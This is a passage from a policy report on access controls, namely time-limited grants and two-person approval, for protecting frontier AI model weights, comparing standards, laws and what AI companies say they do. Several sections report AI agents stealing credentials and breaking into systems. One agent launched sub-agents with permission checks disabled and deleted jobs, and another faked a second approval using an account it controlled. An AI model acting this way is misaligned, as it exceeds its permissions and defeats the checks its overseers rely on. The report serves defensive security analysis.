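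US federal agencies have to apply NIST's controls. The U.S. Department of Education's access standard (2025), for example, lists separation of duties and least privilege for moderate-risk and high-risk systems. Private AI companies don't have to apply the controls unless a contract requires it. NIST's rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information include separation of duties. RAND's Level 3 incorporates those rules, so a company that fully met Level 3 would have to divide some duties, even though RAND hardly uses the term "separation of duties".

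NIST is also writing versions of its controls for AI, called overlays. Its January 2026 outline applies least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines". NIST suggests giving training pipelines and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computers. It also expects permissions to change over a model's life, which fits temporary access better than fixed roles.

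That outline is for organisations that use predictive AI, such as a program that screens job applicants. NIST plans separate volumes for AI developers and for AI agents, and those matter more for protecting the weights of a leading model. It hoped to publish the first full draft by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027, but by October 2026 it had published only the outline. NIST says the overlays are voluntary.

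### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must set a security goal that covers insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This requirement is close to RAND's Level 3.

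For unreleased weights, the Code asks signatories to authorise only the people and software that need access, to check those authorisations at least every six months, and to harden the programs that can read the weights, for instance with output limits. This implies least privilege but doesn't require just-in-time access, since an engineer could keep the same permission from one check to the next without ever having to request it. Nor does the Code prescribe full segregation of duties. Signatories can use other measures that meet the same security goal.

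California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law therefore covers tampering, which RAND left out. It doesn't mention just-in-time access or segregation of duties, and leaves the choice of measures to the company.

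SB 53 can still make a voluntary measure enforceable. If a company's framework promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, and the company lets one person approve a copy alone, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The drawback is that a company risks much less by promising only "appropriate access controls" than by making a precise commitment.

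New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 and set it to take effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on a published plan that includes cybersecurity and leaves the design of access controls to the company. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

### A precedent from banking

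Bank regulators have described the separation between developing and validating models more clearly than any of these AI laws do. In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use for tasks such as setting credit limits. It said that the people who validate a model should generally not develop or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically.

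Besides independence, the guidance called for reviewers with the expertise to find faults, incentives to look for them, and enough influence to get them fixed. An AI company could formally separate training from evaluation and still fall short on all three if its evaluators were junior, hurried and easy to overrule.

The 2011 text was supervisory guidance for banks, so it never bound AI companies and didn't have the force of law even for banks. Regulators can also replace guidance without new legislation. The text is therefore more useful as a model for AI companies than as a statement of what any bank must do now.

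### Which documents name the two measures?

| Document | Limits on standing access | Division of duties | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on weights | Named loosely, as no persistent access | Named for sensitive code and full copies | No |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on techniques | Named, for administrators | Named, from the fourth level | No |
| Thiergart and colleagues' draft | Left to other standards | Named, as dual authorisation and two-person presence | No |
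| NIST's catalogue | Implied by least privilege | Named | Federal agencies; others by contract |
| NIST's AI outline | Implied by least privilege | Left to the general catalogue | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Implied by authorisation and regular checks | Left to the company | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it binds |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the company | Left to the company | Yes, for large developers |
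| New York's RAISE Act | Left to the company | Left to the company | Yes, from January 2027 |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Not covered | Named, for development and validation | No; written for banks |

Even the documents that mention limits on standing access don't specify how long a grant may last. RAND asks for periodic renewal of access, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for its removal after "a defined period". If a company set that period at 30 days and approved every renewal, its forty engineers would have 28,800 hours of access a month, the same as with standing privileges.

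## What do AI companies say they do, and what have outsiders found?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both described systems in which an employee needs someone else's approval to access a model's weights, and the access expires after a set time. Neither description specifies how long the access lasts. Outsiders who have examined the two companies have mostly looked at other things, such as how the companies monitor their AI agents.

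### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic's 2023 post *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have persistent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way and argued that young AI companies could too. In October 2024, Anthropic included the same idea in a list of planned safeguards, which it called non-binding.

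Anthropic had built its system for controlling access to model weights by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was its first model under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights. According to Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

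Requiring separate authorisation for each request is stricter than RAND's loosely worded rule against persistent access. The physical key also keeps out an intruder who has stolen only a password.

Anthropic's description leaves out who may approve a request and whether the requester can choose that person. A corrupt engineer who can pick his approver is much more likely to find a willing one. The description also covers only employees. The servers that run Claude need the weights too, and software can't touch a security key, so Anthropic presumably has other rules for the servers.

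In the same report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work it still had to do. Some people or systems could therefore get around some of its controls in 2025, although it didn't specify which controls.

Anthropic's Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, says that by February 2026 a second employee had to approve requests for weights and for "other sensitive resources". Users of privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour. This limits how long a stolen login is useful, but an engineer with an eight-hour grant would still need her colleague's approval only once. Another control rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid. This should help with stolen tokens that keep working after an administrator disables an account, unless the thief is already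 inside the network.

A security blogger's summary of the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the same ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without showing which six. The February list had one visible redaction, on two-party approval. Anthropic may have found more exceptions or become more careful about recording them. Publishing the exceptions would help a thief, so the redactions are reasonable, but they prevent readers from judging how completely any one control applies.

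Anthropic has also published security goals. By January 2027, it wants to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could solve the problem Norwegian hospitals had with logs too large for anyone to check, if the AI doesn't raise too many false alarms. By July 2027, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of improvements.

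RAND requires isolated networks at its highest security level. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run work in prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the reduction.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes AccessManager, a service the company built to manage employees' permissions. Each resource has a policy that determines who may approve access to it, and access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from multiple parties. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a specified period unless someone renews them. OpenAI didn't say whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the original request. If it doesn't, an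 engineer could get approval once and keep renewing her access for years.

AccessManager also used GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to help employees request narrower access. Employees often request a broad role because they don't know which narrow one would be enough. A researcher could search for the files she needed, and GPT-4 would suggest roles that gave access to them. She would check the suggestion, and so would the approvers if the policy required approval.

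Baumer and colleagues' experiment suggests that a researcher and her approver might both accept a role that is too broad when a model suggests it. But without the model, the researcher would probably ask for the broadest role she knows, and the model's occasional mistakes are probably better than that habit.

OpenAI said it was "vital" in some cases to allow exceptions for research, with other safeguards to compensate. It didn't say how many exceptions existed or who could grant them.

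### OpenAI's statements in 2026

OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework is less specific about access than the 2024 post.

| Subject | What OpenAI described in 2024 | What it states in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Multi-party approval for storage that holds weights | Multi-party approval, as an example of an access control |
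| Expiry | Grants to sensitive resources expire unless renewed | Not mentioned among the security measures |
| Review | Not described for existing grants | "Regular review" of access through interfaces |
| Records | Access decisions should be auditable | Detailed logging, as an example; provisioning "may be" logged |

OpenAI calls the framework's list of measures non-exhaustive, so it may still use expiring grants even though the list omits them. SB 53 also gives OpenAI a reason to be vague, because a company that says only that it "may" log something would hardly be breaking a commitment if it didn't.

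In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and some of the company's own research systems, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reconfigured its research environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. Some standing privileges therefore remained two years after OpenAI described AccessManager. OpenAI didn't specify whether they belonged to employees or to software. At least some probably belonged to software, since the agents had stolen credentials and AccessManager was designed mainly for researchers and developers.

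OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August, as were many jobs involving Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitored.

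These delays are weak evidence of how much just-in-time access alone would disrupt work, because OpenAI was also building stronger sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted code), cutting research jobs off from the internet and expanding its monitoring. It gave no separate figure for reducing standing privileges, which may have been one of the less disruptive changes. But the delays show that a company may have to halt important work if it postpones these changes until after an incident.

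Under one of OpenAI's new rules, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it flags a probable breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is similar to a just-in-time request that lapses if nobody answers it, except that OpenAI still relies on people to pause the activity.

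### Google, xAI and companies that publish their weights

Court cases and incidents have revealed parts of other companies' controls. Linwei Ding's prosecution showed that Google used logging and badge checks, and xAI disclosed its review policy for Grok's prompt only after someone had bypassed it. These disclosures cover documents, code and prompts, so they don't show how Google DeepMind or xAI decides who can copy weights.

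Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have published the weights of many of their models. Approval rules can't keep published weights secret, but they can still protect unreleased models, research techniques and users' conversations. Requiring a second person to approve changes could also stop an insider from planting a hidden behaviour in a model before its release. This check is more important when the weights will be published, because the developer can't correct copies that others already have.

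SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that models from Meta and Anthropic hacked real systems during tests by Irregular, an AI security firm. A company that tests its models through a contractor therefore also has to consider what the models can access from the contractor's test environment.

### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

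Anthropic's Level 3 security standard covers "internal employees", along with criminal groups, corporate spies and other attackers. A footnote considerably narrows the coverage of employees by dividing insiders into two groups based on their access to systems that process model weights.

| Group | Access to systems that process weights | Does the standard cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic insiders | None, either persistent or time-limited | Yes |
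| Sophisticated insiders | Persistent, or able to request time-limited access | No |

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. It includes a careless new engineer who is allowed to request an hour's access, but not an expert hacker in the sales department who lacks that permission.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect. According to its change log, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a foreign government or are under its control. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders.

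Two-party control governs the people who can request access to weights, but after the change, the standard doesn't require protection against any of them. So when Anthropic says that it meets the standard, it isn't claiming to be protected against the employees who use the system. Two-party control can still stop an intruder who takes over one of their accounts, and it may well deter or catch a dishonest employee.

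The main public dispute was about people outside the company. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and some of these companies also compete with it. A critic argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that "insiders" couldn't reasonably include those companies' staff. If so, theft by them would count as corporate espionage, which the standard does cover. In the discussion that followed, the critic argued that data-centre executives could probably arrange to steal the weights, because their staff have physical access to the machines.

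An Anthropic employee replied that the May 2025 change had put this threat out of scope. At the current level of AI capability, the employee was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and thought that security which stopped most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that danger. The employee didn't think rival cloud companies added much to the danger.

The two then disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. The critic estimated that Anthropic's apparent reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas other readers had expected 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to weights, and said "sophisticated insiders" was meant to refer to people with that authorisation. The footnote, however, refers to access to systems that process weights, a much larger category. The employee didn't know why Anthropic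 had worded it that way and offered to push for a clearer version.

This clarification helped the critic in one respect, because if the standard excludes only authorised people, it again requires Anthropic to be well protected against a data-centre technician with no right to see the weights. The employee believed Anthropic was, but added that this wasn't their decision and that they didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners.

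Another participant defended the cloud companies, saying that Amazon's Nitro hardware gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data. NCC Group, a security company, found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. Anthropic also requires partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against insiders. The critic had the better argument about the wording, but none of this evidence came from a physical attack on machines holding Claude's weights, so it can't settle whether Anthropic was keeping its commitment.

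Anthropic kept the definition in its February 2026 report and explained the exclusion by saying that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. Yet it seems to regard this defence as necessary for the industry as a whole. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy recommends that AI companies guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

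### Eligibility as a serious form of access

In a footnote, Anthropic puts people who can request time-limited access in the same category as people who always have access. This is sensible for guarding against an employee who intends to steal weights, because she can wait for a task that gives her a good reason to request access.

Measured this way, just-in-time access achieves much less. In the earlier example, it greatly reduced forty engineers' hours of access, but the number of sophisticated insiders stayed at forty. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one of them is corrupt is 33 per cent, however long their sessions last. Letting only ten engineers request access would reduce that chance to about 10 per cent.

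Companies should track the number of people eligible to request access as well as the hours of access, as RAND does with its caps. A company that adopts just-in-time access might end up with more eligible people than before, because adding someone feels harmless when every request needs approval.

The footnote goes too far in treating employees who are eligible for access as equal to those with persistent access. An eligible employee, or an intruder using her account, has to convince a colleague and leave a record, whereas an employee with persistent access doesn't have to do either. Separate categories would have shown readers how much Anthropic expected its approval system to achieve.

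### Access outside the approval systems

In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that access remained possible for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not take any model weights.

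Two-party control protects the model's weights, and the contractors only wanted to use the model, so that control did not fail here. The incident shows that protecting the weights still leaves the use of the model unprotected. A short-lived key would have helped only a little, because the contractors could have used the same flaw to get another key until Anthropic fixed the flaw.

The same labelling platforms had a longer-lasting fault. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors used Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to the summary of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, much like letting one person both change a safeguard and keep its logs. Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts from 133 million exchanges and found no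 worrying misuse.

In another incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because the jobs disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no records to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have blocked the bypass, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

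### What outsiders have tested

Both companies cite outside audits. A SOC 2 Type II audit checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months, and ISO 27001 certification covers how it manages security. These audits can cover access approvals, but the companies choose which systems to include. In 2024, OpenAI was still "exploring compliance regimes" for its research environment, where it keeps unreleased weights. Its 2026 framework cites both audits but doesn't specify whether they now cover that environment.

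METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. A METR researcher also spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI use.

| Outside work | What it examined | What the public can learn from it |
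|---|---|---|
| Audits of Anthropic's early Level 3 controls | Their design | The auditors suggested important improvements |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits of both companies | General security controls and management | The companies passed |
| Penetration test of OpenAI's research environment, by 2024 | Whether testers could break in | The test took place |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Evidence and reasoning | METR's detailed opinion |
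| METR researcher's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring | Whether it could be evaded | Several new weaknesses, some since fixed |

Only the last of these produced a public finding from an attempt to defeat a control, in this case monitoring. The published results don't show how often Anthropic's approvers refuse requests or whether AccessManager removes access on time.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a critical essay from 2026, rates leading AI companies' overall security at roughly RAND's Level 3 and notes that OpenAI has published less detail than Anthropic. That rating seems too high for Anthropic, because Level 3 is supposed to stop insiders and Anthropic excludes those with the most useful access. The essay also credits Anthropic with one Level 4 measure, allowing only approved software to run on employees' devices.

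The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, incidentally found a weakness in second-party approval during a hacking challenge in July 2026. It ran the challenge 122 times, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets. One agent submitted a change to a public software project with malicious code hidden inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change. The same trick could work at a company whose system checks only that two accounts took part.

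Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, to request an external review of each Risk Report. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when that report came out, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to internal information than outside reviewers usually get. If that access includes the approval logs, the evaluators could count refused access requests and check when each grant of access ended.

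## How much do these measures reduce misuse and breaches, and what do they cost?

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether just-in-time access or segregation of duties reduces breaches or insider misuse, at AI companies or anywhere else. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents, found no randomised trial of any measure. Only two of the 18 studies covered identity and access management, and neither isolated the effect of just-in-time access or segregation of duties.

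The closest controlled evidence comes from laboratory studies. The tests of AI agents described earlier compared broad and narrow permissions under the same attacks and found that narrow permissions greatly reduced harm, but the attacks were simulated and the researchers knew the tasks in advance. *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (Jan Schikora, 2011), an economics experiment on people, found more corruption when pairs made the decision than when individuals did. The pairs could discuss the decision first, and the result suggests that a second person can encourage misconduct as well as prevent it. This may not apply to an approver whom the system picks at random and who gains nothing by agreeing.

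### Permissions that nobody uses

Most of the access that companies grant goes unused. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* describes a 2026 study by the software companies Oso and Cyera of 2.4 million workers and their 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, 96 per cent of the permissions went unused, and the average worker used about 60 of 1,500. Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* gives a similar figure in its title, and Microsoft's older *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* put the share in use at 1 per cent.

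All these companies sell tools for managing access or protecting data, so they have a reason to publish large numbers. But the figures are so lopsided that the general finding is probably right, and a company could remove most of its standing permissions without anyone noticing on an ordinary day.

A count of permissions doesn't measure how much safer the company would be, because it gives reading a calendar the same weight as copying model weights. Some unused permissions are also necessary. An engineer may go 90 days without restoring a backup and then need to do it urgently, which is a good reason to make her eligible for that permission instead of removing it.

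Long-lived credentials are becoming more common, despite years of security advice against them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20 per cent in 2023 to 30 per cent in 2026. AI services can also inherit excessive permissions. According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, 18 per cent of organisations have roles with seriously excessive permissions that Amazon's AI services can take on immediately.

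### How often attackers and employees misuse accounts

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly all from November 2024 to October 2025. Excluding breaches that began with an employee's mistake or misuse, attackers first got in by abusing credentials in 13 per cent of cases and by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent. But stolen credentials played some part in 36 per cent of breaches, so many attackers seem to use them after getting in by another route, which is when standing privileges help them most.

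SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* says that brokers sell access to an ordinary account for around $700 and to an administrator's for around $1,300. The $600 difference is roughly what criminals pay to avoid having to gain higher privileges themselves. That is small compared with the value of a leading model's weights, so removing standing privileges may deter an opportunistic criminal but do little to hinder an intelligence service.

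Verizon also examined 157 known techniques for stealing credentials or gaining privileges, and concluded that restricting permissions helps against about 65 per cent of them. It wouldn't necessarily stop 65 per cent of attacks, because attackers can choose the techniques that still work. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* discusses a similar exercise, in which researchers estimated that a British set of basic controls would at least partly counter 98.5 per cent of the software flaws affecting four imaginary companies. According to the review, the real figure is probably well below that, partly because the exercise picked flaws at random and assumed that companies installed updates promptly.

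Deliberate misuse by employees caused 766 of the breaches in Verizon's data, just under 4 per cent, while mistakes caused 1,750. The most common motive for misuse was convenience, at 60 per cent, and only 33 per cent of misuse cases involved money. If those shares hold for all 766 cases, employees seeking financial gain caused about one breach in a hundred.

That figure is probably too low, since employees who misuse access they legitimately hold are hard to detect. It also counts every breach equally, while an AI company's main concern is a single theft that would be much worse than an ordinary breach. A low frequency across all industries is weak evidence about that risk.

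### What insurance claims suggest

The best statistical evidence for controlling privileged access comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, whose *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance records from November 2020 to November 2021. Companies that did not use a dedicated tool to manage administrator rights on employees' computers were 2.92 times as likely to report a claim or a possible claim as companies that did. Of the measures studied, only hardening (enforcing secure settings across a company's systems) had a larger ratio, at 5.58.

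Rights on employees' computers differ considerably from access to model weights, and the questionnaire didn't cover whether the rights expired. A more serious problem with the method is that the analysts looked at each measure separately, so the 2.92 figure may include the effects of everything else that careful companies do.

Another result from the same study shows how misleading these ratios can be. For a rule requiring a second login factor on every administrator account, the ratio was 0.85, meaning that companies with the rule were about 18 per cent more likely to report a claim or possible claim. The rule itself is unlikely to have caused the increase. A better explanation is that companies with more to lose are more likely to adopt the rule, or that the result is statistical noise. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a survey of research on measuring cyber risk, shows how simple statistical relationships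 of this kind produce spurious results, and there is no good reason to accept the 2.92 at face value while rejecting the 0.85.

The rankings have also changed between studies. Musselwhite (2025), in *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk*, reports that Marsh McLennan's 2025 update placed incident response planning fourth, behind measures that included software for detecting attacks on individual devices and logging and monitoring activity. Since those two measures were both in the top three, hardening and privileged access management can't both have kept the first and second places they held in the earlier study. In a separate IBM study that the 2024 review covered, identity and access management ranked only twelfth out of 26 factors by effect on the cost of a breach.

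### What investigators found in insider and fraud cases

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected cases of insider misuse for more than twenty years and recommends both least privilege and separation of duties. In 2005, it published a study with the US Secret Service of 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged computer systems. Most of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when they joined, but fewer than half still had authorised access when they attacked. Most took over accounts, used shared ones or created secret ones. A time limit on each person's official permissions would not have prevented this.

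An earlier study from the same project found a different kind of insider in 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms. In 87 per cent of the incidents, the insiders used simple, legitimate commands. Splitting a transaction between two people is more useful against such employees than restricting administrator rights, because they never had those rights.

These studies are useful for understanding how insiders operate, but they include only insiders who were caught. CERT had no comparison group of organisations that followed its advice, so its recommendation depends on judging what would have stopped each case. The earlier table of six AI incidents has the same weakness.

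*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 fraud cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33 per cent of cases and an override of existing controls in another 19 per cent. The overrides are a reason to have software enforce segregation of duties, since written rules were evidently not enough.

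ACFE compared losses at organisations with and without 18 anti-fraud controls, but segregation of duties was not one of them. The closest was job rotation and mandatory holidays, which RAND also recommends for highly sensitive research techniques. According to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the median loss was 49 per cent lower at organisations with this control. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a fraud, so the comparison covers the size of frauds, not how many the control prevented.

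The survey also shows what happens when people cooperate.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Fraudsters working alone steal much less, which supporters of segregation of duties could cite in its favor. But nearly half of the cases involved at least two people, so needing an accomplice clearly does not always prevent fraud. ACFE thinks groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. Larger frauds may also need more people. If segregation of duties prevented many small frauds by individuals, those frauds would be missing from the table, and collusion would make up a larger share of the cases that remain.

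The accomplice is often someone the company's rules don't cover. In ACFE's breakdown of accomplices, suppliers made up 29 per cent and customers 11 per cent. Unlike ACFE, CERT's 2012 study of fraud in US financial services found that collusion was uncommon, but the accomplices were again mostly outsiders. The two studies cover different industries and countries, so neither reliably estimates how often an AI engineer would find a willing colleague.

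### Two organisations that removed access

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, leaked secrets from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In response, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators and said the NSA would cut their number by about 90 per cent, mainly through automation.

In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the NSA had not effectively reduced its number of privileged users. The agency no longer had the spreadsheet from its original count, so nobody could measure the change properly. Nghia Pho, an NSA developer, kept taking classified material home until March 2015. His case does not prove that the two-person rule failed, because he wasn't a system administrator using the access that the rule covered. The NSA's experience is better evidence that such a reform is hard to carry out,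 even with a large budget and a very public reason to try.

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after Chinese and Russian state hackers broke into its systems. The company reported that by September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer or test areas in its cloud). In July 2025, it said it had replaced internal applications' overly broad access to customers' content in more than 1,000 cases, work that took more than 200 engineers.

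These numbers measure what Microsoft removed, and each removal leaves an attacker with fewer potential targets. Microsoft did not publish figures for intrusions before and after the removals. Even with those figures, nobody could tell how much of any drop came from removing access, because Microsoft was also improving its logging, key storage and network defences.

### Why correlations cannot show cause

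IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, only 40 per cent reported using access controls on AI models and data. The correlation looks convincing, but it does not establish that missing controls caused the attacks.

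Suppose that both questions measured the same thing. The approximate numbers would then be:

| | AI breach | No AI breach | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls on AI | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| No access controls on AI | 110 | 251 | 31% |

Organisations without access controls appear nearly eight times as likely to have an AI breach as those with them. This could have several explanations other than access controls preventing most breaches.

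The questions may not measure the same thing. An organisation that has just suffered an AI breach is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", even if it would have called them proper a month earlier. Companies that restrict access to AI may also install updates faster, train staff better and keep their AI systems off the public internet. IBM traces many of the incidents to vulnerable applications, compromised connections between programs and badly configured cloud services, and access controls would fix only some of these problems.

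The sample is also a problem because it includes only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind, so it would leave out any company whose good access controls had prevented every breach. IBM (2025) found a similar pattern a year earlier, when 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches of AI models or applications and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls. That survey has the same weakness, so it doesn't resolve the problem.

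IBM also sells data security products, and such interests are common in this field. Okta, for example, sells identity software, and its *New report* announces that better identity security could cut potential losses by billions. Vendors are unlikely to publish findings that their own products are useless. The 2024 review notes, as some reassurance, that its strongest results favoured routine work, such as installing updates quickly, over any product on sale.

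A proper trial would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. If 1 per cent of companies suffered a serious insider incident each year and a rule halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 4,700 companies with the rule and 4,700 without it to detect the effect by the usual statistical standards. Only a handful of companies train leading AI models, but they could measure things that happen more often, such as how many planted requests approvers catch, or how far authorised hackers get with one stolen account before and after the company removes standing privileges.

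### Waiting for approval

Few companies publish how long their staff wait for access, but researchers have measured a similar delay, the time a colleague takes to review a code change. *Modern Code Review* (2018) found that the median review at Google took less than four hours from start to finish. Earlier studies of projects at other companies, including Microsoft, had found medians of about 15 to 20 hours. Getting a second person's approval can therefore take anywhere from a few hours to a working day or more, depending on how well the company organises it.

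Requiring approval from more distant approvers seems to harm a team's performance more. Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software teams, reported in 2019 that teams needing approval from an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that such approval made changes less likely to cause failures. This is another correlation, and companies may impose boards on teams that already perform badly. The research also concerns accidental failures rather than sabotage. DORA recommended review by a colleague instead, which still prevents anyone from making a change alone.

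The forty engineers in the earlier example file 1,440 requests a year. If each request takes the engineer five minutes and the approver three, the total is 192 hours, about a tenth of one full-time job. Waiting could take much more time. If engineers sit idle for half an hour per request, they lose 720 hours. A four-hour wait per request would total 5,760 hours, though they would spend most of that time on other work.

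As the earlier table of approvers suggests, having a few more approvers reduces the number of long waits. With three approvers, about 180 requests a year would still be unanswered after an hour, compared with 45 with five.

### Interrupted research and slower repairs

Time limits work better for a two-hour copying job than for research. A 60-hour test would need eight consecutive eight-hour grants, and if one renewal failed overnight, the researcher might lose the whole run. Exploratory work is also awkward, because a researcher often can't say which files she needs until she has looked at some of them. OpenAI's delays in 2026 give some idea of how much a large security overhaul can slow work, but not of how much expiring permissions slow it by themselves.

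Strict access controls can also slow repairs. In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the buildings, where protections against tampering made it slow to get in and change the equipment. Facebook's head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, said he thought the daily protection was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. An AI company could reasonably accept the same tradeoff for copying weights, but it would be harder to defend for the power to shut down a model that is causing harm.

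Narrow roles add administrative work because there are so many of them. Six duties, ten projects and separate permissions for testing and live systems make 120 roles, which form 7,140 pairs that might conflict. The European bank mentioned earlier, with its 1,300 roles, had about 844,000 pairs. Software can check the pairs, but someone has to decide which are dangerous and keep those decisions up to date as projects begin and end.

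### Workarounds

Inconvenient rules can themselves cause breaches. Verizon's typical example of misuse for convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work at home. She means no harm, but the company can't protect the data there. An AI researcher might likewise keep a private copy of a dataset because the approved route is too slow, and a company that counted only approved requests would think its controls were working well.

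Shared accounts are the most damaging workaround, because they defeat both just-in-time access and segregation of duties. Hassidim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 medical staff and found that 73.6 per cent had used a colleague's password to get into patient records. People chose whether to take part, so the true share could be quite different, and hospital staff face pressures that AI researchers don't. But the staff had professional duties of confidentiality, which suggests that training alone won't prevent sharing.

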